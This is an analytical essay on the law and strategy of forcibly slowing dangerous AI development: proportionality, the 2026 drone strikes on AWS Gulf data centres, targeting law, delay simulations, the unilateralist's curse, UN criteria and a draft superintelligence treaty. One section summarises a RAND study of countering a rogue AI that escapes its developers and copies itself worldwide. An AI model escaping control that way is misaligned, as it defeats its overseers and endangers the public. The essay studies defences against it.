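A countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury caused by the other side's wrongful act. After Hungary abandoned the joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted the river and took between 80 and 90 per cent of the water on the shared stretch for its own use. The International Court of Justice agreed that Hungary had broken the treaty but found the diversion disproportionate. Similarly, if State B wrongfully let the company's system steal files from a few of State A's ministries, State A could not respond by disabling the data centre that runs State B's banks,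 because the harm would far exceed the injury. This would be true even if nothing milder would make State B comply, although the lack of a milder option is a strong argument in self-defence.

Once an armed conflict exists, an attacker must also compare each attack's expected harm to civilians with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This rule binds both sides, whoever started the war. If State A bombs the data centre in peacetime, it starts an armed conflict, so the rule applies from the first bomb. State A's commander may count the military effect of destroying the building as an advantage, but not the justice of the cause or the general danger of advanced AI.

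A bombing therefore has to pass both the self-defence test and the test for individual attacks. If State A bombs an empty data centre in the second month without hurting anyone, it may satisfy the rule on civilian harm, but it still has no right to use force. If it bombs during a real attack from State B, it may have that right but still break the law by killing more patients than the military gain justifies.

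### Using the least harmful means that works

Necessity here is the duty to choose a less harmful measure if it would achieve the same aim. It is separate from the plea of necessity, which excuses a state for breaking an obligation. If State A can stop the attacks on its grid by blocking the system's traffic at its own border, it may not bomb the data centre. State A may consider something more harmful if blocking fails because the system finds new routes within minutes.

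People who disagree about whether an intervention is necessary often disagree about its aim. If State A wants to prevent the company from finishing its model this year, spoiling a training run may be enough. If it wants to make sure that State B never builds such a system, no mild measure will succeed, and perhaps no violent one will either. A government can therefore rule out every mild option in advance by choosing a sweeping aim. State A would judge necessity more honestly if it first worked out how many months it needs to protect its own grid and hospitals, and then looked for the least harmful way to gain them.

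Even the least harmful measure that works may do too much harm. In that case State A has to accept some of the risk.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The best-documented bombing of data centres began before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iranian Shahed drones hit two buildings in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to companies and governments. A nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires damaged more equipment, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

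AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres far enough apart that an accident in one should not affect the others. The design can cope with losing one zone. Iranian drones put two of the UAE's three zones out of action, as Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports. Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank had disruptions, as did the taxi and delivery company Careem and the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan.

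In the first days, AP described the disruption as localised and limited, unlike the worldwide outages that faulty AWS software had caused in the past. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Most customers had already moved, using backups where they had them, but AWS has not published how many had not moved.

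Iranian state television reported that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which carried out the attacks, had wanted "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The IRGC also claimed that it chose the Bahrain site because AWS ran US military work there. AWS declined to comment.

On 31 March the IRGC threatened 18 American technology companies, which it accused of supplying targeting data for assassinations, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres in Dubai*. NDTV, citing the Financial Times, reported that another drone hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain the next day. The IRGC then said it had destroyed Amazon's cloud centre there in retaliation for the killings (Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026)).

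In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain infrastructure with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026) noted in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* that nobody could independently verify the claim. According to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes*, Iran was retaliating this time for an American attack on its unfinished Darkhovin nuclear plant. If the July attack took place, it hit a cloud region that had been offline for about three months, so it is hard to see what military advantage Iran could have expected.

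No public evidence shows that any armed force was using the buildings. The US military does use Amazon's cloud, but its contractors must normally keep its data inside the United States or on American bases. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware thought that the strikes might have affected "contractor and non-operational data", but not the more sensitive government work. A plausible reason for armed forces to use the Gulf sites would be to run AI in a nearby data centre, since data takes longer to travel to a distant one.

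Iran probably knew no more than the public about whether the United States or Israel used these sites for military work. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by two researchers at the British defence institute, calls it "highly unlikely" that Iran knew. They suggest that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and to bring the war into ordinary people's lives. Neither of these war aims is a military advantage in the legal sense. Nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop a particular AI model, so the strikes are useful evidence of what happens when a state bombs a shared data centre, but much weaker evidence of how a state would act against a dangerous AI system.

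### When a data centre is a lawful target

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, examines the strikes under the law of armed conflict. It leaves aside whether Iran had any right to use force against the UAE and Bahrain.

Under that law, an attacker may aim only at military objectives, and everything else is a civilian object. To be a military objective, a data centre must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

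A commercial data centre meets the first part fairly easily if an army uses it to process intelligence, plan operations or run AI for choosing targets. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough, because the building that the drones hit must itself serve the armed forces. "Purpose" covers future use, so the attacker does not have to wait for the army to move in, but it must be almost certain that the army will.

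The second part depends more on the situation. If an army trained a model in a data centre last year and now runs it elsewhere, destroying that centre brings no definite advantage. In Just Security's view, if the army keeps copies of its data at several sites, destroying one still brings an advantage, but a small one that can justify only a little civilian harm.

State A could not meet this test in the fourth month, when it knows only that the company's model can break into a power grid. The company is still training a commercial product. By the fifth month, State B's armed forces have given the model a list of targets, and State A could argue that the data centre has a military purpose. State A would still need a separate right to use force.

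An attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. The Pentagon's law of war manual requires commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. They do not need absolute certainty. How much doubt they may accept depends on the value of the target, the chance the attack will succeed, and the harm to civilians if they are wrong. But they must decide before they attack, so they cannot bomb a data centre to find out what was inside. Iranian state television described the IRGC as doing this.

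This rule is difficult to apply to cloud computing. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) points out that providers move work between buildings according to demand and hide these movements from outsiders for good security reasons. A centre that processes drone footage in the morning may be running a supermarket's accounts by the afternoon. An attacker will rarely be sure what a centre is being used for, so it would rarely attack if it took the presumption seriously.

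Klonowska and Schmitt give no final verdict on the Amazon strikes because so little is public. If the centres had no military use and were not about to gain one, the strikes were unlawful. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call the strikes likely war crimes. The legality of an attack depends on what the attacker could reasonably have known beforehand, so if RUSI is right about how little Iran knew, Iran's case is weak. Later proof that an American unit had been using the servers would not strengthen it.

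### Servers that soldiers share with hospitals

The data centre in the running case also serves banks and hospitals. If State B's armed forces start using it, it becomes a "dual-use" object, and the whole building can become a military objective. States and lawyers disagree about how to count the civilian parts:

- The United States and Israel hold that an indivisible building is a military objective throughout. An attacker does not have to weigh the loss of civilian servers inside it, though it must still weigh harm to people and to neighbouring buildings.
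- The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many others hold that the attacker must count the civilian parts. It would have to consider the hospitals' servers, and use a more precise method if a feasible one would gain the same advantage.

If State A bombs the building, the choice between these views can decide whether the attack is lawful, because fire and water will probably ruin every server inside. The ICRC's view also gives State A more reason to use a cyber operation against only the army's servers.

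The two views differ less on the harm that matters most. Under both, an attacker must count foreseeable injuries and deaths, including indirect ones, so State A would have to count patients who die because a hospital loses its records. Inconvenience does not count under either view. According to Just Security, customers in Dubai who could not reach their bank accounts would not count unless the outage led to physical harm such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether a loss of service that hurts nobody physically ever counts, or whether data is an "object". On the narrowest reading, AWS's permanent loss of its customers' data would not count, though the customers may regard it as worse than a broken wall.

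Moffet and Travers argue that bombing a data centre shared by an army and civilians risks being indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot single out the army's servers. They cite the Tallinn Manual, which treats a cyberattack on a mainly civilian data centre as indiscriminate if the attacker could have hit the military servers more precisely. But if no more precise method is available, that passage does not apply, and the American and Israeli view would allow the bombing as long as it was proportionate. Moffet and Travers are therefore partly arguing for a stricter law than those states accept.

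The Lebanese digital-rights organisation SMEX argues that data centres should not be lawful targets, but it also wants governments and cloud companies to keep military and civilian work apart. States already have a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from attack. South Korea has a separate data centre for its armed forces, and North Korea's 2017 attack on it did not affect civilian services. State B could do the same, which would protect its hospitals but also make an attack on the military data centre easier to justify.

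### Data centres struck in Tehran

American and Israeli forces also bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, according to Moffet and Travers, who found too little information to judge whether the attacks were lawful. SMEX cites reports that one of the centres had links to the IRGC.

On 11 March, while Bank Sepah was processing salaries for military personnel, a missile destroyed a building that Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) identifies as the bank's digital security centre. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said it was full of employees. Online banking at Bank Sepah and another state bank, Bank Melli, was down that day, but The Jerusalem Post reports that the disruption had begun a day earlier with an apparent cyberattack. The missile may therefore have killed or injured people without adding much disruption. Paying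 soldiers contributes less directly to military action than processing intelligence does, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it is enough to make the building a lawful target.

The strike closest to an intervention against AI came on 6 April. A US-Israeli attack damaged the data centre at Sharif University of Technology, which supports Iran's AI platform, along with laboratories and a mosque, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Israel had announced that it would attack military infrastructure that it alleged the Iranian army and the IRGC were using inside universities. Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Stikes* mentions no casualties. The attack's legality depends on what the army was running in the data centre, which Israel's general allegation about universities does not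 establish. An AI platform is not a military objective merely because an army might find it useful one day.

### How much delay destruction buys

An attacker must be able to say what the harm would achieve, which with AI is usually delay. In a computer simulation of strikes on American and Chinese computing capacity, even extensive attacks caused a delay of only roughly one to five years.

The simulation assumes that a country reaches a given level of AI, such as superintelligence, once its "effective" computation hits a set target. Effective computation is the raw power of the country's chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on them. The simulation forecasts how fast each country's stock of chips will grow, and assumes that algorithms improve faster when researchers have more chips for experiments. It then removes part of the stock and measures how much later the country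 reaches the target. China starts with about 14 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its share falls to 9 per cent by the time of the attack because the simulation assumes that the United States will have closed some of China's channels for getting chips.

Destroying up to 90 per cent of a country's existing computing capacity causes surprisingly little delay, because each year's new chips add more computing power than the previous year's and the country soon makes up the loss. Attacks on the factories that make and package advanced chips cause almost ten times as much delay at their peak. But they work best early, before anyone has seen a dangerous model, and by the time State A had good evidence of danger, State B might already own the chips it needed.

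Attacking data centres and factories together keeps the delay high for longer. The longest delays come from a campaign that also destroys 90 per cent of new capacity every month, which amounts to a permanent war. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years.

A government can also adapt to an attack. It could give its leading developer 90 per cent of the surviving computing power and have it use all of that power for research instead of serving customers. In the simulation, this nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack on data centres and factories. After a weaker attack, the leading developer may end up with more computing power than it would have had without the attack, which would speed up what the attacker wanted to prevent.

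These results depend heavily on the assumption that the defender keeps building as fast as it planned. Private investors might refuse to fund data centres that an enemy keeps bombing, which would lengthen the delay unless the government replaced their money. The simulation also covers only computing power, so it does not estimate the effect of killing researchers or cutting electricity supplies. Amazon's experience suggests that repairs can be slow. More than six months after the first drone strikes, AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE and had put off its next update on Bahrain until early 2027. But a government racing to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to rebuild quickly, whereas AWS could send its customers to other regions and had little reason to hurry repairs within reach of Iranian missiles.

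A delay of a few years could be valuable if the attacker used it to negotiate or repair its defences. But the attacker would have to hit several dozen sites in a country with nuclear weapons to cause that delay. MAIM, the regime of mutual sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes, would have to rely on less drastic measures to last for decades.

### Stopping an AI that has already spread

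The most extreme case for causing harm is a rogue AI that has escaped its developers' control and is copying itself around the world. Some players in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise suggested using electromagnetic pulse weapons against such an AI. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025) examines that idea and two others. Vermeer assumes that the AI threatens humanity or the survival of the US government, and that the United States must act alone and fast.

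In an electromagnetic pulse attack, the United States would explode nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion creates a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. The pulse is strong enough to do this only over about 100,000 square kilometres, an area roughly the size of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150.

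Data centres may survive the electromagnetic pulse better than most buildings, since windowless metal walls can cut its strength tenfold. Power grids and ordinary people's electronics would fare worse. The attack would also look exactly like an American first strike to other nuclear powers. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable. That seems right, since the attack would probably cripple the human defenders more than the AI.

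Shutting down the internet would stop copies of the AI from spreading or working together. The United States could try to do this in several ways:

- It could force the largest network operators to stop announcing the routes along which data travels. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States.
- It could shut down the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail within a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
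- It could disconnect the undersea cables and the exchanges where networks meet. Hitting the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but more than a thousand exchanges and many private links would remain.

None of these methods removes the AI from the machines it is already on. People would have to track down the copies without the internet, while hospitals, banks and water companies also tried to operate without it.

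The last option is to release specialised AI against the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply across the world's computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete it. The hunter could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But if its makers restrict the hunter enough to stay in control, it may be too weak to win, and with fewer restrictions it may become a second rogue AI. Vermeer thinks this approach is more likely to work than the others, though nobody has built such a tool.

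All these measures would do enormous harm to countries that had nothing to do with the AI. Even a grave threat justifies that harm only if the measure is likely to work, because a failed measure adds to the damage. Where officials can identify the machines involved, cutting power to a group of data centres would do far less harm, and Vermeer suggests it as a better choice than a pulse attack. He left such local measures out of his detailed study because he was looking for methods with global reach. Local measures depend on other governments' willingness to act on their own territory, so he recommends planning with those governments before a crisis.

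### State A's options in numbers

State A can now compare three ways of slowing the company: ending its supply of chips and cloud services, corrupting its training run, and bombing the data centre. The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works.

Suppose State A needs 18 months to repair the weaknesses in its power grid and hospitals that the system could exploit, and the company will deploy the system in six months. State A would then be exposed for 12 months, and each month of delay, up to 12, would shorten that exposure by a month. Suppose also that if State B retaliates with force, 2,000 people will die across both sides.

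| Measure | Expected delay | Civilian deaths from the measure itself | Chance of armed retaliation | Expected deaths in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending supply | 3 months | 0 | 1% | 20 |
| Corrupting the training run | 4 months (an even chance of 8 or none) | 2 | 5% | 102 |
| Bombing the data centre | 12 months | 80 | 50% | 1,080 |

The two expected deaths from the cyber operation come from a 5 per cent chance that the malware spreads to hospitals and kills 40 patients. The 80 expected deaths from the bombing are 20 staff and 60 patients.

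Let *d* be the number of deaths State A expects in each month that the system runs before State A's defences are ready. The expected number of lives a measure saves is *d* × delay − total deaths. If *d* is 50, ending supply saves 130 lives, the cyber operation saves 98, and the bombing causes 480 more deaths than it prevents. If *d* is 100, the cyber operation saves the most lives by a small margin. If *d* is above about 122, the bombing saves the most.

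Those values of *d* are not far apart. Suppose the system would kill 1,000 people a month if someone used it against State A. A 5 per cent chance of such use makes *d* 50, and a 15 per cent chance makes it 150. State A's choice between an export ban and an air raid could therefore depend on a difference of ten percentage points in the estimated chance of use, the figure its spies are least able to supply.

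Changing the other assumptions gives the following results. Each cell shows the values of *d* for which that measure saves the most lives. If *d* is below the lowest value in a row, State A should do nothing.

| Assumption | Ending supply is best | Corrupting the run is best | Bombing is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 7 to 82 | 82 to 122 | Above 122 |
| State A can finish its repairs in 9 months, not 18 | Above 7 | Never | Never |
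| The company already has all the chips it needs | Never | 26 to 122 | Above 122 |
| The company keeps copies of the unfinished model abroad, so bombing or successful sabotage gains only 1 month | Above 7 | Never | Never |
| After a bombing, State B gives the company other computing power, so the delay is only 3 months | 7 to 82 | Above 82 | Never |
| State B cannot retaliate | Up to 2 | 2 to 10 | Above 10 |

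The row on faster repairs gives a numerical example of the duty to use a less harmful means. If State A needs only three extra months, ending supply provides all of them, and a longer delay has no further value. State A can also reduce its need to three months by spending more on repairs, which harms nobody in State B.

If the company has copies of the system abroad or can replace its computing power, there is no case for bombing, however dangerous the system is. State A would therefore need to know where the company stores its backups, and how State B's government would respond, before it could claim that a bombing was worth the deaths. An export ban can work only if the company still needs chips. Six months before deployment, the company may well have all its hardware, and a ban would then cause no harm but would not stop the deployment.

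The calculation treats the people of both states equally, which State A's government may not do, and it ignores economic losses. It uses an average for the cyber operation, although State A would get either eight months or nothing. Even if bombing came out better in the calculation, that would not make it lawful.

If State B cannot retaliate, the calculation favours bombing when *d* is only 10, because most of the expected deaths in the original figures come from the war that follows. The rule for individual attacks does little to solve this problem, because it counts the staff and patients whom State A's own bombs would kill, and their number is the same whether or not State B can fight back.

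## Who decides, one actor or a collective body

State A and other governments will each estimate how dangerous the company's system is, and some will overestimate it. If each may act on its own estimate, the government with the highest estimate decides for all of them.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs and cools the whole planet. No government is selfish, but the highest estimate of the net benefit determines whether the particles are released, and the highest of twenty estimates is usually too high. Auctions have a similar problem, because the bidder who most overestimates the value of the goods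 tends to win.

Suppose an intervention would be a mistake, and each of *n* actors has an independent chance *p* of launching it anyway. The chance that all hold back is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 per cent, that chance is about 23 per cent for five actors and 40 per cent for ten. If five governments each assess ten harmless AI systems, with the same independent 5 per cent chance of error each time, the chance that at least one system is wrongly targeted is about 92 per cent.

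In a fuller model, each actor's estimate is the true value of the act plus a random error. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of that error, a single actor goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time, and at least one of four actors does so about half the time. If the act is three times as harmful, at least one of five actors goes ahead less than 1 per cent of the time. The curse is therefore mainly a problem in close cases, such as State A's.

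These calculations assume that the actors make errors independently and act in good faith. If five allies all rely on the same intelligence report, an error in it misleads all of them, so the chance of a mistake stays near 5 per cent however many allies there are, and a vote among them would not reduce it. A government whose own companies compete with the target gains from a successful attack even if the system was harmless, so mistaken interventions are probably more common than calculated. The same arithmetic applies to AI companies that can act against a rival on their own.

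### Remedies, and the danger of too many vetoes

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an actor that could go ahead alone should become less willing to do so, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to achieve this.

The actors can share their evidence and reasoning. For State A, this would mean showing its test results to other governments, which might endanger its informant. People often disagree even after seeing the same facts.

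An actor can also correct its own estimate. State A should ask what it would believe about the company's system if it learned that every other capable government had assessed the danger and decided not to act. In one version of the model, an actor should go ahead whenever it expects any benefit if it is the only one able to act. If two actors could each go ahead, each should require an expected benefit of 0.54 standard deviations, and if four could, a full standard deviation. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes people for assuming that the unilateralist's curse afflicts every group of actors, however they reason. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational actors could avoid it, but doubt that real people can do the calculation. A government would also need to know how many others could sabotage the same training run, and states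 keep those abilities secret.

The last remedy is for each actor to keep its own opinion but defer to the group on whether to act. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action, though that person could still judge badly. It is better to defer to existing laws and institutions, or to a majority vote among those able to act. If secrecy rules out a vote, State A can still estimate how the others would vote and act on the likely outcome.

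A collective body that votes on intervention must decide who can vote. Only a few states could sabotage a frontier training run, but many more would suffer if sabotage led to war. Limiting the vote to capable states also excludes governments that chose not to build such abilities because they thought them dangerous, which tilts the result towards intervention. However, a state that intends to intervene whatever the result has a weak claim to a vote.

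If everyone must agree, the actor that most underrates the benefit of an intervention can block it for the whole group. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. The table compares three decision rules for a group of five in which each member independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a harmful intervention and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly opposing a necessary one.

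| Rule | Chance that a harmful intervention goes ahead | Chance that the group fails to carry out a necessary one |
|---|---|---|
| Any member may act | 23% | Almost none |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All five must agree | Almost none | 23% |

Majority voting looks far better than either extreme, but it loses much of that advantage if members rely on the same sources or vote with their allies.

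Another objection is that, historically, many people who defied their colleagues turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access would presumably have voted against it. They admit that the historical record may not support conformity, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, builds on this admission. But they reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection also has less force for military action, because a country whose data centre is attacked may retaliate with missiles, whereas people can respond to a leaked document or a heretical theory with arguments.

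### The Security Council and the panel's five criteria

The United Nations already has a collective body for decisions about force. In September 2003, six months after the invasion of Iraq, Secretary-General Kofi Annan warned the General Assembly about states that reserve the right to act alone or in ad hoc coalitions. He called that position a "fundamental challenge" to the principles on which peace had rested since the UN's foundation, as quoted in *When is it right to fight?*, a speech by a member of the High-level Panel that Annan then appointed.

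In its 2004 report, the High-level Panel accepted that preventive force might sometimes be justified, but said that a state with good arguments and good evidence should take them to the Security Council, which would decide. If the Council refuses, the panel reasoned, there is still time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, because the threat is by definition not imminent, and the state can raise the military option again later. The panel thought that letting one state act preventively without approval would mean letting every state do so.

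It proposed five questions for the Council to ask before it authorises force:

- **Seriousness of threat.** Is the threatened harm clear and serious enough to justify military force?
- **Proper purpose.** Is the main purpose to stop or avert the threat, whatever other motives there may be?
- **Last resort.** Has the Council explored every non-military option, and are there reasonable grounds for believing that the others will fail?
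- **Proportional means.** Are the scale, duration and intensity of the action the minimum necessary?
- **Balance of consequences.** Is there a reasonable chance of success, and are the consequences of acting unlikely to be worse than those of doing nothing?

Unlike Weinberger's and Blair's tests, the panel's list has no test of whether the intervener's own interests are at stake. State A's plan to bomb the data centre might pass the first test in the fourth month, when State A has evidence that the model can break into a power grid. The plan would fail the third test because State A still has peaceful options, which is also why a plea of necessity would fail. It would also fail the fifth if copies of the model exist abroad.

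The panel wanted the Security Council and the General Assembly to endorse the criteria in formal declarations, but governments did not adopt them at the UN's 2005 World Summit. A critique published by the Hoover Institution argues that the panel ignored the incentives that states respond to. This is largely fair, since a permanent member that wants to protect its own AI developer can always claim that a peaceful option remains. The criteria might still be useful, because a government that votes against action would have to explain which of the five is not met, and others could try to meet it.

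An accused state that sits on the Council can also vote on its own case. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. If State B is a permanent member, it can veto a resolution against its own company, and if State A is one, it can veto a resolution condemning its attack.

Some scholars defend the Security Council veto. *The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane 2004) cites the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit". He thought it was safer for the Council to be unable to act when great powers are in sharp conflict. The argument is serious for AI interventions, because the Council would otherwise be authorising an attack on a nuclear power. The veto would prevent a war even if the permanent member that used it was wrong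 about the AI system.

The panel's claim that a refusal leaves time for other methods is less convincing for AI. If the company copied the weights abroad in the meantime, State A could return to the Council with a stronger case but no longer have a military option.

### Penalties for being wrong

Buchanan and Keohane proposed a scheme to hold both supporters and opponents of preventive force accountable for their claims. A state that proposes force first makes a contract with a diverse group of other states. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees to let an impartial body evaluate the action afterwards. If that body finds that the state's claims were inaccurate or its force disproportionate, the state faces sanctions. States that opposed the action can also face sanctions if the evaluation goes against them. If the Council blocks the proposal, the state can take it to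 a coalition of democratic states, which would run its own reviews before and after any action.

This is much stricter than the duty to report self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Under that duty, the state reports on itself, no criteria are set, and an unfavourable report has no stated consequences.

A powerful state might agree to pay compensation and then refuse. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it deposit assets beforehand, as in the 1981 settlement that ended the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran. A deposit would also discourage weak claims based on secret evidence, even if the state never shows that evidence to other governments. Suppose State A must deposit $10 billion and loses it if reviewers find that the threat was not real. State A expects to lose $1 billion if its spies are 90 per cent sure of the threat, but $6 billion if they are only 40 per cent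 sure.

An intervening state with a veto could try to block the findings. Adapting an idea from the lawyer Thomas Franck, Buchanan and Keohane suggest that the Security Council could decide in advance that votes on the reviewers, their report and any penalties are procedural. Such votes pass with nine of the fifteen members and can't be vetoed. But a permanent member might try to veto the decision to call them procedural, which diplomats call the double veto. The plan therefore probably needs the agreement of all five permanent members, who are most likely to agree before any of them knows whose attack the reviewers will examine first.

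An attack on an AI system would be harder to review than the Iraq war, which Buchanan and Keohane had in mind. Nine months after invading Iraq, the United States had occupied and searched the country without showing that it had weapons of mass destruction. Bombing a data centre may destroy the evidence. If a copy of the model survived, reviewers could test its capabilities, but they could not establish whether anyone would have used it against State A. But if governments blocked an intervention and the system then shut down hospitals, everyone would see the result. Reviewers would therefore find it easier to blame the opponents of action than its supporters, and governments with doubts might vote for an attack to avoid sanctions.

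The coalition of democracies has other weaknesses. It would exclude China, so only one side of the most important AI rivalry could bring a case. The states judging a US case would mostly be US allies, many of which share its intelligence and would make the same errors. The coalition's approval would not make an attack lawful either. Under Article 53 of the UN Charter, even an established regional organisation needs the Security Council's authorisation for enforcement action, and an informal coalition has no greater power. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a reply to Buchanan and Keohane in the same journal, goes further and disputes their argument that preventive force can sometimes be justified.

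### Article XII of the draft superintelligence treaty

*Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, a later article by Buchanan and Keohane, explores supplementing the Security Council with arrangements in which states commit themselves in advance. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* takes a similar approach to superintelligence. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Its drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and offer the text as an illustration.

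In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a newer version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. It changes who governs the treaty but leaves Article XII, on "Protective Actions", almost unchanged. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the same arrangement, and the paper's July 2026 conference version also keeps the new governing body.

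Both drafts ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount of computation. The drafts also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the training limit, while a site the size of Project Rainier would take about 36 minutes.

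The drafts define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would be hard to prove that a company was trying to build that, so Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. An accuser then has to prove how much computation the training run used, but doesn't have to prove what its owners intended.

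Article XII sets out what may follow:

| Element | Provision |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Credible evidence that any state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is conducting or imminently intends to conduct prohibited work aimed at superintelligence |
| Earlier steps | Measures such as economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations" |
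| Permitted acts | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, military attacks on AI hardware, and physically disabling particular facilities |
| Limits | The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, with no annexation, regime change or wider military aims |
| Public statement | The intervener explains its purpose, identifies its targets, states when it will stop, and promises to stop then |
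| Termination | The treaty body certifies that the work has ended, the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or the intervener itself finds that the threat has passed |
| Reprisals | Other parties may not retaliate, impose sanctions, or treat an action that meets the conditions as aggression |
| Later review | The treaty's Executive Council examines whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted, and may order more monitoring, demand the surrender of AI hardware or call for sanctions |

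Under Article XII, each party decides for itself whether the evidence is credible and can attack without anyone's approval, so the article does not remove the unilateralist's curse. If ten parties could attack and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of doing so by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would still be about 40 per cent. Inspections should make mistakes rarer, and if they cut each party's chance of error to 1 per cent, the overall chance would fall to about 10 per cent. But the November draft promises all of the technical body's information only to the United States and China, while giving every party the same right to act.

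The duty to try sanctions first may also have little effect, because almost any violation is time-sensitive if a large site can break the limit in under an hour. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that leaves the agreement but keeps its chips might give others little time to respond. They considered a stricter plan that would decommission existing chips, but are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough.

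The drafters reply that no treaty can stop a state from acting alone if it thinks its security requires it. They prefer to state the rules openly, because a clear threat deters violations better and written conditions make abuse easier to identify. They also set short deadlines for resolving disputes, hoping that states will wait for a ruling. These are reasonable arguments for having rules, but the drafters overlook that the ban on reprisals gives an intervening government less reason to recheck its evidence, because it expects no retaliation or sanctions from the other parties.

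### Force against states that never joined

Article XII is meant to cover states outside the treaty, but under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Governments inside the treaty could therefore promise not to punish one another for bombing an outsider, but that promise would not remove the outsider's right to be free from attack.

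Article 103 of the UN Charter is a further obstacle because it places a state's duties under the Charter above its duties under any other treaty. Buchanan and Keohane note that the Charter's limits on preventive force would therefore override even the Genocide Convention. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. If the ban on aggressive force is such a norm, a clause that permits preventive bombing of outsiders may have no legal effect.

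The position is less clear for states that do join, because they arguably consent in advance to action on their territory. The African Union's founding treaty offers some precedent, since it gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. Supporters of such clauses argue that they do not conflict with the UN Charter, because it does not prohibit force used with consent. Critics reply that a government must be able to withdraw its consent before force is used, which State B would certainly try to do.

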